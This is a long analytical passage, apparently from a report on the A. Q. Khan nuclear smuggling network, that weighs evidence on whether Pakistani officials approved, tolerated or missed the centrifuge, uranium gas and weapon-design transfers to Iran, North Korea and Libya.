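Other objections are harder to dismiss. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Did North Korea really bribe Pakistan?* (2011), Tad Farrell, who runs the website NK News, writes that North Korean correspondence after 1997 used the country's own Juche calendar, sometimes with the ordinary date beside it. The letter has only the ordinary date. He also finds the English too natural for a North Korean translator and thinks it reckless to mention bribes in writing. Fitzpatrick considered phrases such as "I am hoping" more typical of South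 Asia. He also noticed that the name of the Workers' Party was missing its apostrophe, an error he had never seen in a North Korean communication.

The language suggests that someone in Pakistan drafted the text. That person could have been a forger or someone helping the North Korean embassy with its English, though the embassy is unlikely to have given a local helper a letter about bribing the army chief.

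The Post's tests are also weakest against Khan, the most obvious suspect. He was one of the few people who knew the details, so their accuracy does not rule him out as the writer. He had presumably received genuine letters from Jon and could have copied a signature from one. The experts had only a copy of the letter, so they could not date the ink or paper.

The best argument that the letter is genuine remains that it puts Khan in charge of the exports and describes the ISI as an obstacle, when he had been blaming foreign suppliers and Pakistan's security agencies. Still, it supports the accusation he cared about most, that generals had taken money, and a careful forger might have included some awkward details to make it convincing. It is more likely genuine than not, mainly because American officials and Heinonen knew from other sources of similar payments. The letter alone is not strong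 enough evidence to convict Karamat. The United States had investigated the alleged corruption before it saw the letter, and gave up in about 2005 without a firm result, partly because Pakistan would not let American officials speak to Khan.

### Why would the ISI obstruct an army deal?

Kang's wife died of shotgun wounds in Islamabad in 1998. According to the letter, the ISI was trying to kill Kang and hit her by mistake. If the ISI was trying to kill the man who coordinated the trade, the army as a whole cannot have been running that trade.

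*For the Love of Money* (Henderson 2011) gives several other explanations for the shooting. A Pakistani military investigation found that a neighbour's cook had fired the watchman's gun by accident. The most common theory is that the ISI did arrange the shooting, but targeted Mrs Kang because it thought she was telling Western intelligence agencies about Pakistan's dealings with North Korea. In that case the ISI was protecting the trade, which is the opposite of what Jon believed. Henderson also suggests that Kang had angered someone through private business. Khan told Henderson that Kang had tried in 1997 to buy Russian maraging steel, the very strong steel that P-2 rotors need, and that British authorities had seized a sample on its way to him.

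The shooting had too many possible motives to be evidence of what the ISI thought of the centrifuge exports. The passage is more useful as evidence of what the North Koreans believed. Jon was apparently paying two generals while complaining to Khan about an intelligence agency led by another general, so he did not think he was dealing with a united Pakistani state. If the ISI was interfering with the nuclear trade specifically, it must have known about it, and the exports were not "undetected" even if nobody at the ISI had approved them.

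The letter mentions an "Airforce Boeing" that Khan had been able to send to North Korea. The specialist takes this as a sign of military collaboration. It suggests that the air force would lend Khan a plane, but he could have requested one for the missile programme, or to take Mrs Kang's body home, which the letter also discusses. It is weaker evidence about the centrifuges because, according to both Khan and the letter, those travelled on a North Korean aircraft.

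### A bribe to a general and a payment to the treasury

If North Korea had paid Pakistan's treasury for the centrifuges, the state would have been the seller, and officials would have had to record the money and explain what it was for. A bribe buys the consent of one officer, who then has to hide the payment from his government. It shows that he agreed, but not whether the government would have.

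The specialist at Arms Control Wonk gives three reasons to think these were bribes. The money went to two senior officers personally, whereas a state payment would have gone to a functionary. Part of it was in diamonds and rubies, which would be an unusual way to pay a government. The main transaction also looks like an exchange of centrifuges for missile technology, so Pakistan would not have expected cash as well.

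Khan said Karamat wanted the money for secret army funds, which would make it something between a bribe and a state payment. If Karamat spent it on army operations, the army would have profited from a sale that the elected government knew nothing about. But Khan could only repeat what Karamat had told him about the purpose. The story also suited Khan, since it made him look like the army's courier rather than the man who had bribed its chief. No one has published a record of where the cash went after it reached Army House.

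Pakistan may have gained from the exchange even if the generals pocketed the money. Its foreign currency reserves were dangerously low in 1996, so paying in technology would have been attractive. Musharraf insisted that "whatever we bought from North Korea is with money", according to the Arms Control Association. The specialist thinks that may be true of the missiles North Korea delivered, but probably not of the factory it set up in Pakistan to make more. Khan also wrote that the North Koreans taught KRL to make krytrons, fast switches that help detonate a nuclear weapon.

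Khan shared what looks like the state's motive here. KRL was building the missile, and as its director he would have wanted the North Koreans to stay and cooperate whether or not the government had agreed to barter. The bribes are also a reason to doubt that the exchange was official policy, because North Korea should not have had to pay the army chief millions of dollars to carry out something his government had already decided. This is not conclusive, since officials sometimes take a share of an official deal. But nothing published so far supports "directed", and "approved" is the best description of the machines sent under Karamat, provided that Khan told the truth about him.

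The United States declined to pursue the question very far. In March 2003 the State Department told Congress it had reviewed the facts about possible transfers to North Korea and decided that they "do not warrant the imposition of sanctions". The Arms Control Association interprets this as the United States accepting Pakistan's denial of involvement.

### What Libya bought, and where it came from

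Libya's dealings with Khan began much earlier than Libya first admitted. The history it gave the IAEA in December 2003 started in 1995. In 2007 members of the network told inspectors about earlier contacts, and Libya then added the details. In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell centrifuge technology, but Libya decided the project was beyond its abilities. Talks resumed in late 1989, and in January 1991 Libya received some drawings and parts, which it did not think were worth the price. After the Security Council imposed an embargo in 1992, much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

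The date of the first offer, January 1984, weakens Khan's defence. He wrote that he acted for Libya after Dr Niazi told him that the prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, had cleared it. That could explain the talks of 1989, when she was in office, but not an offer made when Zia ruled and her family opposed him. Khan also wrote that the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had supported the Bhuttos and Niazi financially during those years. That would give Bhutto a motive to return the favour, but Khan offered no evidence that she did.

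The table lists what Libya received from 1991 on, based mainly on the IAEA's reports. The IAEA calls Libya's centrifuges L-1 and L-2, which correspond to the P-1 and P-2.

| What Libya received | When | Did it have to leave a guarded site in Pakistan? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings and some P-1 parts | January 1991 | The drawings did not; the parts may have done |
| 20 assembled P-1s and parts for 200 more | 1997 | Almost certainly, at least for most of them |
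| Two P-2s and two small cylinders of UF6 | September 2000 | Probably, for the centrifuges |
| One large cylinder of UF6 | February 2001 | Not necessarily |
| Nuclear weapon design | Late 2001 or early 2002 | No, because the network had its own copies of sensitive files |
| Large quantities of P-2 parts, without rotors | From December 2002 | Mostly no, because foreign factories made them |

Pakistan's guards therefore mattered most at the beginning. In 2004 the IAEA reported that most of the P-1 parts, including rotors, were believed to have come from one country, which it did not name. Some had particles of enriched uranium on them. The parts that Pakistan sent for testing in 2005 helped the agency conclude that the contamination came from foreign equipment, as it had with Iran. Somebody had to get these complete or nearly complete machines out of a Pakistani facility while Karamat was army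 chief. No witness claims that he or any other officer approved their export to Libya.

The network depended much less on Pakistan for the main order of 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. It used manufacturers and shippers in 13 countries, including Pakistan, and collected the goods in Dubai. The IAEA concluded that the know-how came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. An army chief could have stopped all exports from Kahuta in 2002 and most of these parts would still have been supplied.

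### The factory in Malaysia

On 4 October 2003, authorities at the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and seized five containers bound for Libya. The wooden boxes inside carried the logo of SCOPE, a precision engineering company near Kuala Lumpur. The contents included 2,208 centrifuge casings, enough for a little over a fifth of Libya's order.

The Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) traces the order back to Tahir, the Dubai businessman who managed the network's exports. He offered SCOPE a contract for what he said were oil and gas components, then sent the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner to supervise the work. SCOPE made 14 types of part and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Tinner took back each drawing when a component was finished and erased the files from the company's computer,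 telling the staff he was protecting trade secrets.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. This is believable, because Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the parts could not confidently identify them as centrifuge parts. Malaysia did have an interest in this conclusion, though, and Khan wrote that the prime minister's son owned the factory. The company papers in *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, from the American research institute ISIS, support the police account of how SCOPE got its material. They include a delivery note for an aluminium tube, and ISIS says SCOPE turned each such tube into two P-2 casings.

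The seizure did not stop every shipment to Libya. Tahir said that a consignment from a Turkish supplier was also on the BBC China and reached Libya, and that he sent electrical equipment there two weeks later.

### Khan and Tahir describe the same meetings

Khan and Tahir agree that they met the Libyan official Mohamad Matuq Mohamad in Istanbul, Dubai and Casablanca, but disagree about what happened there. Tahir told the Malaysian Police that the Libyans asked Khan to supply centrifuges in Istanbul in 1997, and that several more meetings followed between 1998 and 2002. Khan wrote that Matuq wanted to begin with a small laboratory, perhaps hidden on a camel or goat farm, and that he advised Matuq to send people abroad for training first. Khan said he listened at later dinners while Tahir and Matuq discussed late payments.

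Libya's purchases fit Tahir's account much better than Khan's. Libya received centrifuges in 1997, the year of the Istanbul meeting, and later ordered thousands more, which is hard to reconcile with Khan's claim that Matuq had a small laboratory in mind. Khan also weakened his own denial. He insisted that KRL had "nothing whatsoever to do" with the Malaysian factory, but in the next paragraph he described asking two KRL employees to send it their CVs after Tahir said he needed engineers. One of them, Mohammed Farooq, had run KRL's foreign purchasing. Neither took the job.

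Tahir had reason to shift responsibility, because the police were questioning him about a seized cargo that he had shipped. He described the group as a "loose network" with no head or deputy head. President George W. Bush had called Khan the network's "leading scientific mind as well as its primary salesman", according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. The two descriptions are partly compatible. Khan made the first offer, supplied the design and met the customer, while Tahir handled the orders and the money. The European suppliers had known Khan since the 1980s and could deal with Tahir directly, so the business did not need daily instructions from Khan.

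The network did not need Khan's laboratory to supply Libya. Khan lost control of KRL in March 2001, before SCOPE began production and before Libya received the weapon design, and the network went on supplying Libya for more than two years afterwards. The Pakistani government had taken away his access to Kahuta but left him free to travel and use his contacts in Dubai.

Two shipments in Tahir's account still involve Pakistan. He said Khan told him in about 2001 that a Pakistani airline had flown UF6 to Libya, and that some centrifuges, possibly P-1s, had also been flown there directly from Pakistan in 2001 or 2002. Tahir was repeating Khan and could not remember the airline's name. If the flights took place, officials at a Pakistani airport might have handled the cargo but would not necessarily have known what it was. Libya said the two P-2s were delivered in September 2000, so Tahir may have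 had the date or model of the centrifuges wrong.

### The weapon design

The drawings and manufacturing instructions for a nuclear weapon were the most dangerous thing Libya received. The Arms Control Association cites reports that the documents included Chinese text and described a 1960s bomb that used HEU. Pakistan is widely thought to have received such a design from China. The IAEA examined the paper and tried to date the printing. By 2008, with help from Pakistani authorities, it had identified the "likely origin and transfer route" of most of the sensitive information, but it did not publish them.

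Pakistan's government had little apparent reason to want Libya to have this design. Libya could not build the weapon, and the Chinese text risked exposing China, Pakistan's most important military partner. A private seller had a simpler motive, money, and the Arms Control Association reports that Khan made more than $100 million from Libya alone. This argument from motive would be weaker if investigators found that an official had handled the papers.

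The network's use of electronic files makes an official's involvement even harder to trace. According to the IAEA, much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, including material on weapon design, and some members had documents on making bomb components that were more recent than a related document found in Iran. A crate has to pass a gate every time one is exported, but once a file had left Pakistan, the network could sell it repeatedly without further help from anyone at Kahuta.

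Foreign governments also failed to stop this sale. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that it took place at least 18 months after American and British intelligence had concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring and had identified Libya as a suspected customer. The agencies had been watching and waiting. Nobody takes this as proof that the American and British governments approved of the sale, and Pakistani officials who knew something and did nothing may not have approved either. But those officials had more power to stop Khan and less excuse for leaving him alone.

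### Where did Libya's uranium gas come from?

Libya imported about two tonnes of UF6 in 2000 and 2001, nearly all of it in one large cylinder. The IAEA found natural uranium in the large cylinder and in one of two small ones, and depleted uranium in the other small one, so the Malaysian police were wrong to describe the gas as enriched uranium. Libya would have had to enrich it before using it in a bomb.

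In early 2005, US National Security Council officials Michael Green and William Tobey told China, South Korea and Japan that North Korea had exported nuclear material to Libya. Press reports said scientific tests supported this, though the White House declined to discuss them, according to Fox News' *White House Urges North Korea to Resume Nuclear Talks*. The new charge was serious because North Korea would have been helping another country towards a bomb.

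In March the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had in fact concluded that North Korea supplied the gas to Pakistan, and Pakistan sold it to Libya. The Post's sources were two unnamed officials, according to Fox News' *Report U.S. Misled Allies on Nuclear Exports*. The gas had reached Pakistan in a container owned by the Pakistani government, and a Pakistani company had shipped it to Libya through Dubai. The officials had no evidence that North Korea knew about the sale to Libya. They said the briefings had hidden Pakistan's role because Washington needed its help against al-Qaeda.

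The White House called the Post's article "flat wrong" in a letter quoted in One Free Korea's *The Libya ‘Scandal,’ Part II*, a blog post sympathetic to the administration, and said the briefers had made clear that the sale went through Khan's network. Some evidence supports this. Lewis (2005), in *Did the Bush Administration Lie to Allies about North Korea?*, cites a South Korean official who called the article "70% correct" and said Green had disclosed the Pakistani involvement but had exaggerated North Korea's guilt. A February New York Times report, quoted in One Free Korea's *The Pakistan Connection*, had also said it was unclear whether North Korea knew the gas was going to Libya. The briefers therefore probably did not conceal Khan's part. The more serious charge is that they did not mention the government-owned container or explain that North Korea might have thought it was selling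 to Pakistan.

The American embassy in Seoul answered that it was "irrelevant" whether North Korea had meant the UF6 gas for Khan's network or for Libya. This is partly right as a judgment of how dangerous North Korea's exports were, since selling UF6 to a smuggler was reckless. But selling it to the Pakistani state would have been a different act. American allies already knew about nuclear dealings between North Korea and Pakistan and regarded them as a matter between governments.

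The laboratory work supported a narrower claim than the one made in the briefings. Uranium retains traces of other elements from its ore and from the plant that processed it, so scientists can compare the impurities in a sample with those in material from known sources. The IAEA did this with Libya's gas and reported in 2008 that it had found no match in historical databases, although it had established the route the cylinders took. This did not rule out North Korea, because a match is possible only if the databases contain material from the right plant. By 2011 the agency had concluded that the gas in a cylinder shipped in 2001 "very likely" originated in North Korea, according to *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* (Albright and Brannan, 2011).

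Khan had unintentionally given some support for this in his 2004 statement. He wrote that the North Koreans at Kahuta had brought samples of UF6 for analysis and that KRL found them not pure enough. So North Korea was apparently making the gas, or trying to, before Libya's large cylinder arrived. Khan also claimed that nobody could have removed two tonnes of gas from Kahuta without leaving a discrepancy in its accounts. That claim could be true even if he arranged the sale, provided the gas came from North Korea and never entered KRL's stock.

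The American scientists may have been right about the uranium, even though officials drew the wrong conclusion from it. Even if it came from a North Korean plant, investigators would have to answer several more questions to show that North Korea sold it to Libya. An isotope or impurity test can settle only the first question in the table.

| Question | Best available evidence | How firm is the answer? |
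|---|---|---|
| Where did the gas originate? | The IAEA's 2011 assessment | "Very likely" North Korea |
| Who first received it? | Unnamed American officials | Pakistan, but the evidence is not public |
| How did it reach Libya? | The same officials, and the IAEA's work on the route | Probably through Dubai |
| Did North Korea know it was for Libya? | None that the American officials knew of | Unknown |
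| Who in Pakistan agreed to the sale? | Tahir says Khan told him of the shipment | Khan probably knew; nothing shows an official decision |

The Post also goes beyond its evidence in saying that "Pakistan" sold the gas. KRL was a government laboratory, so a container it used could have belonged to the government even if Khan ordered the shipment for his own customer. To show that the state made the sale, investigators would need to know who released the container and what that person thought was inside.

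## Which account fits the evidence best: rogue scientist, faction or state policy?

Writers using much the same evidence have variously called Khan a rogue, a partner of a few generals and an agent of the Pakistani state. They disagree mainly about whether crates of centrifuges could have left a guarded laboratory for years without anyone above Khan finding out.

### The case that Khan acted alone

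Christopher Clary, who studied the network at the US Naval Postgraduate School, was at first undecided about whether Khan was a rogue. In *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004), he judged the evidence indeterminate and wrote that neither explanation made coherent sense. By the end of the following year, he had concluded in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005) that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight".

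Clary's argument depends mainly on motive. The dangers to Pakistan were "too great, the benefits too small", according to a thesis passage quoted by Dawn, while the money showed up in the bank accounts of Khan and his associates. Clary had earlier estimated that Libya paid KRL between $50 million and $100 million. Saudi Arabia reportedly paid China $3 billion for 36 to 40 missiles, so Pakistan would have been risking its relations with Washington for at most a thirtieth of that sum. Clary also doubted that Pakistan had to barter centrifuges for North Korean missiles in 1997, because it already had better Chinese missile technology and a defence budget of nearly $3 billion gave it other ways to pay. The dealings with Iran began before Beg became army chief and continued after he left the post.

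Clary's argument is strong for Libya but weaker for North Korea, where Pakistan did get something it wanted. Clary also assumes that whoever agreed to a sale was weighing the national interest. An army chief who took millions in cash would have had a personal reason to agree, and Beg thought a nuclear-armed Iran would make Pakistan safer. So Clary has a good case against the exports being "directed" but a much weaker one against their being "approved".

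Feroz Khan, the retired brigadier who also writes in his book that A.Q. Khan ran his trade independently, was one of Clary's two thesis advisers. The two men may well have relied on the same inside information, so their agreement should not count as two separate findings.

### The case against the army

*Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006), published in an Indian defence journal, takes the opposite view. Like Cronin and colleagues, Mishra bases his argument on the fact that the army guarded the nuclear sites, but he goes further and thinks it probably also transported nuclear equipment, with the ISI's agreement. He finds it inconceivable that Khan could have shipped anything abroad without approval from other parts of the state. He also quotes Benazir Bhutto: "I don't believe that Khan did this on his own."

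Mishra's other argument concerns dates. General Kidwai said that senior commanders had no clue about Khan's nuclear dealings with North Korea until 2000. Mishra replies that if they learned of them in 2000, Musharraf's government is responsible for what happened next, including the weapon design that reached Libya in 2001 or 2002 and the help to North Korea that continued until 2002. This is the better of his two arguments because it relies on the army's own date and does not depend on how well the guards did their work. But it shows that the government failed to stop Khan, not that it sent the goods.

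### The case for a mixture

The 2007 dossier that Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) rejected both accounts. Two of its chapters, later reposted on a blog as *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009) and *end of aq network* (2009), conclude that Khan made most of the deals on his own initiative, and that Pakistan's leaders ignored them, acquiesced in them and in some cases possibly abetted them. For Iran, Fitzpatrick thinks Khan "probably had some signal, if not explicit permission" from his superiors. He also distinguishes complicity from authorisation, which both sides tend to confuse. An official who knew about a sale was complicit in it but had not necessarily authorised it.

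The dossier's best argument against a state policy is the 1990 offer to Iraq. A government trying to build an alliance with Iran is unlikely to have offered bomb designs to Saddam Hussein, who had just fought Iran for eight years. Someone seeking profit might have, and the intermediary asked for $5 million in advance and 10 per cent on every purchase.

Hassan Abbas, who had unusual access because he took part in an investigation of Khan as a Pakistani police officer, reached a mixed verdict too. According to *The Paradoxical State*, Open Magazine's review of his book, Abbas thinks Beg and like-minded officers backed the help to Iran in the late 1980s. By the mid-1990s Pakistan and Iran were on opposite sides in Afghanistan, and he believes Khan kept helping Iran without the army. He thinks the state arranged the 1994 dealings with North Korea as a barter, but that the later ones, and all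 those with Libya, were Khan's own.

His account fits the evidence well for Iran but is harder to use for North Korea, because the known centrifuge shipments there began in 1997. If the state's barter dates from 1994, it may have covered only missiles, or it may have included nuclear help that nobody has documented.

A writer in Dawn called the IISS's view of Khan as both official and businessman a "laughable and self-serving charade". A mixed verdict can be a way of avoiding a decision. It is useful only if it separates the official sales from the unofficial ones, which requires explaining how goods got out of Kahuta.

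### Who guarded KRL?

All of KRL's security staff reported to Khan, according to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a fact that Mishra's picture of a laboratory under army guard leaves out. The army screened and appointed the officers among them, but most had retired or were about to, and they could expect money and privileges for as long as Khan considered them indispensable. Their task was to keep foreign spies out and protect his secret purchases, and nobody had told them to watch him. Clary adds that such officers were planning for their retirement income and hoped for further work. A guard who opened one of Khan's crates would have been challenging the man who could decide his future income.

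Mishra cites reports that one of the guards' commanders, KRL's head of security Brigadier Muhammad Iqbal Tajwar, went further and helped ship centrifuge parts directly from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 and 1995. After the network was exposed, investigators detained Tajwar and KRL's security director, retired brigadier Sajawal Khan Malik. Pakistan apparently prosecuted neither.

The checks on Khan himself were no better. Clary reports that four agencies screened everyone who joined the nuclear establishment, but that top officials were screened only by their own organisations, so Khan in effect vouched for himself. One of the four agencies, the Strategic Plans Division, dates only from the end of 1998, so Clary is describing the system in its last and probably strictest form. For more than twenty years nobody checked Khan's foreign travel, and his itinerary was a national secret. Only the president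 could question what he imported or exported. During the war in Afghanistan, Pakistan was also secretly moving large quantities of arms, and its customs officers had learned not to ask about military cargo.

All this makes it quite possible that a few hundred used centrifuge parts left Kahuta without anyone outside KRL knowing. A production line would have been much harder to hide. In Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012), David Albright, a physicist and former inspector who has written a book on the network, says Khan had to go abroad for the Libyan order because making 10,000 P-2s at KRL "would have been noticed". KRL also lacked the capacity, so secrecy may not have been the only reason. But if the government had ordered the sale, Khan would have had less need to hide the work from it by having it done in Malaysia.

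The army could also overrule Khan when it was paying attention. *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012) retells an episode from Feroz Khan's book. In May 1998, while Pakistan was preparing its nuclear tests, a KRL official named Fakhar Hashmi visited the Atomic Energy Commission and asked for two bombs for KRL to test. He spoke with such authority that the commission's staff mistakenly thought the government had chosen KRL. General Karamat gave the job to the commission, though he let A.Q. Khan attend after Khan protested. The bluff failed because the decision was too important for anyone to rely on Hashmi's word, but a guard shown a signed pass for some old pumps would have had far less reason to check with army headquarters.

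### A rival nobody believed

The Atomic Energy Commission had strong reasons to report Khan and did so. *end of aq network* describes repeated warnings from the commission, and from some of its younger scientists on loan to KRL, that Khan would greatly embarrass Pakistan if nobody examined his accounts and his business abroad. Officials attributed the warnings to jealousy. The commission had less financial freedom than KRL and had been audited regularly since the 1950s. The two were also fighting in the press, and KRL employed at least 20 journalists to help.

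The rivalry may have given Khan a reason to help North Korea without orders. The commission ran the solid-fuel missile work based on Chinese technology, while KRL had the liquid-fuel missile from North Korea. If centrifuges sped up the North Korean deliveries, they helped Khan fly his missile in 1998, a year before the commission could field its own. Clary's point that Pakistan already had better missiles therefore counts against a barter by the state but not against one by Khan, whose laboratory did not have them.

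KRL was open about its enrichment technology. Its scientists began publishing papers on advanced centrifuges in 1987. At a trade fair in Karachi in 2000, KRL staff told a visitor that everything in their brochure was for sale, including all the components of an enrichment plant and the services to support it. The brochure is good evidence that KRL did not fear punishment for offering enrichment equipment. Any official at the fair could have picked up a copy, so it is hard to believe that officials knew nothing. But the brochure does not identify any buyers, and the government was investigating Khan that same year.

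### What each inquiry found

Pakistani officials looked into Khan's conduct at least seven times between 1989 and 2000. The table follows *end of aq network*.

| Date | What officials learned or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | The head of the ISI told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that A.Q. Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai | The president warned A.Q. Khan to be careful and to stay clear of the ISI |
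| 1996 | General Karamat ordered an audit of KRL and the Atomic Energy Commission | Khan and his supporters resisted, and politicians soon dropped it |
| 1998 | Prime Minister Sharif ordered another audit, and the ISI filled hundreds of pages on Khan's property and bank accounts | Nothing significant |
| 1999 | Musharraf received a report that North Korean nuclear experts were getting secret briefings on centrifuges at KRL | Khan denied it when questioned |
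| After March 2000 | A secret 120-page report listed $8 million in bank accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu | No action |
| 2000 | The ISI searched an aircraft that KRL had chartered to North Korea | It found nothing |
| Autumn 2000 | The ISI reported that Khan was planning a secret flight with stops at Zahedan in Iran | Khan refused to discuss it, and lost KRL the following March |

Much of this comes from Pakistani officials, who had an interest in showing that somebody was watching Khan. But it hardly makes them look good, since nearly every inquiry came to nothing.

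In 1989 the president knew that Khan was meeting people in Dubai, where the network had made its offer to Iran two years earlier. Khan also bought parts for Pakistan there, and the president had helped to arrange the programme's secret funding when he was finance minister. The president warned Khan about the ISI, the one agency that had noticed something, perhaps to protect those purchases or perhaps because he approved of the exports. According to the officials, the ISI had instructions only to protect the programme, so it had not been investigating exports.

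The 1996 audit of KRL, which Karamat ordered, is some evidence against Khan's story about North Korea. Khan says that Karamat began taking North Korean money that year and later agreed to the centrifuge transfer. If so, Karamat would have been taking a risk by sending in auditors. He might have expected the audit to fail or wanted leverage over Khan, but the simpler explanation is that he was honest.

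The financial inquiries of 1998 and 2000 could miss Khan's nuclear exports because investigators could attribute his millions to skimming from Pakistan's own purchases. Playboy describes a dossier in which the National Accountability Bureau, Musharraf's anti-corruption agency, suspected him of such skimming and of taking kickbacks from suppliers. A former case manager at the bureau said that it lacked the political power to prosecute a national hero. A review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask, so that they could deny knowledge if Washington confronted them.

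The 1999 report was different because it named both the customer and the technology. Musharraf's account of it in his memoirs contradicts Kidwai's claim that commanders had no clue until 2000, unless the army believed Khan's denial. The army chief therefore had a specific warning from early 1999 and could have put his own guard on KRL's shipments to North Korea.

The ISI searched the aircraft the next year, after American intelligence had reportedly supplied photographs of centrifuge transfers. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* sensibly infers from the need for an unannounced raid that nobody normally screened such cargo. Both chapters say that someone had apparently tipped Khan off. If so, one part of the state was searching his plane while someone with inside knowledge was protecting him, and neither "rogue scientist" nor "state policy" describes that very well.

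### Why did Khan lose his laboratory?

The IISS dossier presents the Zahedan flight as the final incident that led to Khan's removal from KRL. New rules required him to get formal approval for all foreign travel and business, and he would not explain the stops in Iran. In March 2001 Musharraf retired him from KRL with full honours and made him a special adviser with the rank of federal minister.

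Other explanations for Khan's removal are less dramatic. Kampani writes that Musharraf was tired of the public feuding between Khan and Samar Mubarakmand, a leading scientist at the commission, and moved both men to nominal advisory posts in March 2001. He also mentions American complaints about KRL's exports. Playboy adds that Khan's contract was expiring anyway and Musharraf declined to renew it.

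Mubarakmand's removal weakens the case that Musharraf acted because he had discovered the exports, since nobody accused Mubarakmand of exporting anything. But the exports and a quarrel could easily both have been reasons, and the quarrel was a convenient cover for removing a hero like Khan. Musharraf's later treatment of Khan is more informative. He left him free to travel, and in 2002 Khan went to Mali and other African countries with several senior KRL staff. A government that knew the full extent of Khan's trade and wanted to end it would have taken away his passport.

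### How much should each piece of evidence count?

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should shift a judgment between two explanations. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

The example below uses invented numbers to compare two accounts of one sale, one in which the government ordered it and one in which Khan made it without any official's agreement. Each account starts with a probability of 50 per cent.

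| Evidence | Chance if the government ordered the sale | Chance if Khan acted alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under house arrest, Khan says the government did not authorise it | 90% | 80% | 1.13 |
| Pakistan refuses foreign investigators access to Khan | 95% | 80% | 1.19 |
| A treasury receipt for the buyer's money comes to light | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| A written order from the president comes to light | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |

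Both accounts predict Khan's confession and the government's refusal to let him be interviewed. Together, these two pieces of evidence multiply the odds of a government order by about 1.34, raising its probability from 50 to 57 per cent. Even this increase may be too large, because the two aren't really separate. A government that scripted Khan's confession would naturally keep him from interviewers too. A receipt or a written order would then raise the probability from 57 per cent to more than 99.

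The possibility of forgery can remove most of that effect. Suppose the receipt is only a copy, and there is a 2 per cent chance that someone would produce a false one if Khan had acted alone. The ratio then falls from 100 to 5, and the receipt raises the chance to only 87 per cent. The North Korean letter of 1998 has the same weakness.

Nobody has published a treasury receipt or a presidential order, but this is only weak evidence against a government order if no independent investigator has been able to look for such documents. In the example, the missing receipt lowers the chance of a government order only from 57 to 55 per cent. If outside auditors had searched the treasury's books, with an 80 per cent chance of finding a receipt if one existed, their failure to find one would lower the chance of a government order from 57 to 21 per cent.

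Pakistan examined Khan's bank accounts and had a strong motive to publish evidence of any payment from North Korea, because it would have shown that he was selling for himself. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* notes that by 2007 no such evidence had appeared. This counts against the idea that Khan simply sold centrifuges to North Korea for cash, but not against a trade of centrifuges for faster missile deliveries or his later claim that the money went to generals.

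### A verdict on each transfer

The verdicts depend on who counts as an official. Tajwar was a brigadier, but he worked for Khan. If his help made a sale "approved", then Khan could have approved his own exports. So only people outside KRL count as officials here. A transfer counts as "tolerated" only if officials knew about it or had a warning that named the customer and the technology.

The dossier gives some support to the view that the 1987 dealings with Iran went undetected. Zia's aides support the retired scientist's story that Zia wanted Iran to get nothing substantial. That year's civil nuclear agreement provided for at least six Iranians to train at the PINSTECH institute, which may be where the story that Iranian students learned centrifuge technology at Kahuta came from. But the aides were defending Zia's reputation, and the network was already buying P-1 parts in 1985, when Pakistan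 was moving on to the P-2. At the end of 2006 the IAEA was still asking why the network had been buying those parts.

The possible package of 1989 or 1990 is the hardest to judge. In late 2003 the ISI intercepted two letters that Khan was trying to send to Iran. According to accounts of his meeting with Musharraf the following February, Khan had advised the Iranians in the letters to blame only people who were dead, and he himself was blaming two dead aides of Bhutto. Pakistan has not published the letters. If Musharraf described them accurately, Khan's claim about Imtiaz is very weak evidence, and the case for "approved" depends on Beg's own statements and the accounts of Americans and Pakistanis who heard him.

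Khan's claims about Karamat have more support from other people. It comes from the American officials and Heinonen, who had heard of similar payments, and from Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean defector, who said that Pakistan and North Korea agreed in the summer of 1996 to exchange missiles for enrichment technology. Hwang did not get his story from Khan's papers, which came out years later, but he is not reported to have said who agreed on Pakistan's side. The 1996 audit and Karamat's flat denial count against Khan's claims. "Approved" remains modestly more likely than not.

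After the 1999 warning, the exports to North Korea are better described as tolerated than undetected. No comparable warning about Libya has come to light. The weapon design arrived there in an Islamabad dry cleaner's bag, and a government would be unlikely to send its most valuable secret that way.

| Transfer | Degree | Confidence | Document or witness most likely to change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
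| Iran, 1987: drawings and parts of two P-1s | Undetected, perhaps tolerated | Low | A written record of Zia's instructions about Iran |
| Iran, 1989–90: a possible second package | Approved, if it was sent | Low | Dr Hashmi of KRL, whom Imtiaz reportedly asked first |
| Iran, 1994–96: parts for 500 P-1s, and P-2 drawings | Undetected | Moderate | Brigadier Tajwar's answers to investigators |
| North Korea, 1997–98: P-1s and P-2s | Approved | Low to moderate | The accounts of the army's secret funds under Karamat |
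| North Korea, 1999–2002: later centrifuges and other help | Tolerated | Moderate | The ISI's file on the aircraft search, including who warned Khan |
| Libya, 1991–97: 20 P-1s, parts and drawings | Undetected | Moderate | The papers of the 1996 audit, which might show missing machines |
| Libya, 2000–01: two P-2s and UF6 | Undetected | Low to moderate | The release papers for the government-owned container |
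| Libya, 2001–03: weapon design and foreign-made P-2 parts | Undetected | Fairly high | The IAEA's unpublished findings on the route the design took |

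## When is a state legally responsible for what its scientist does?

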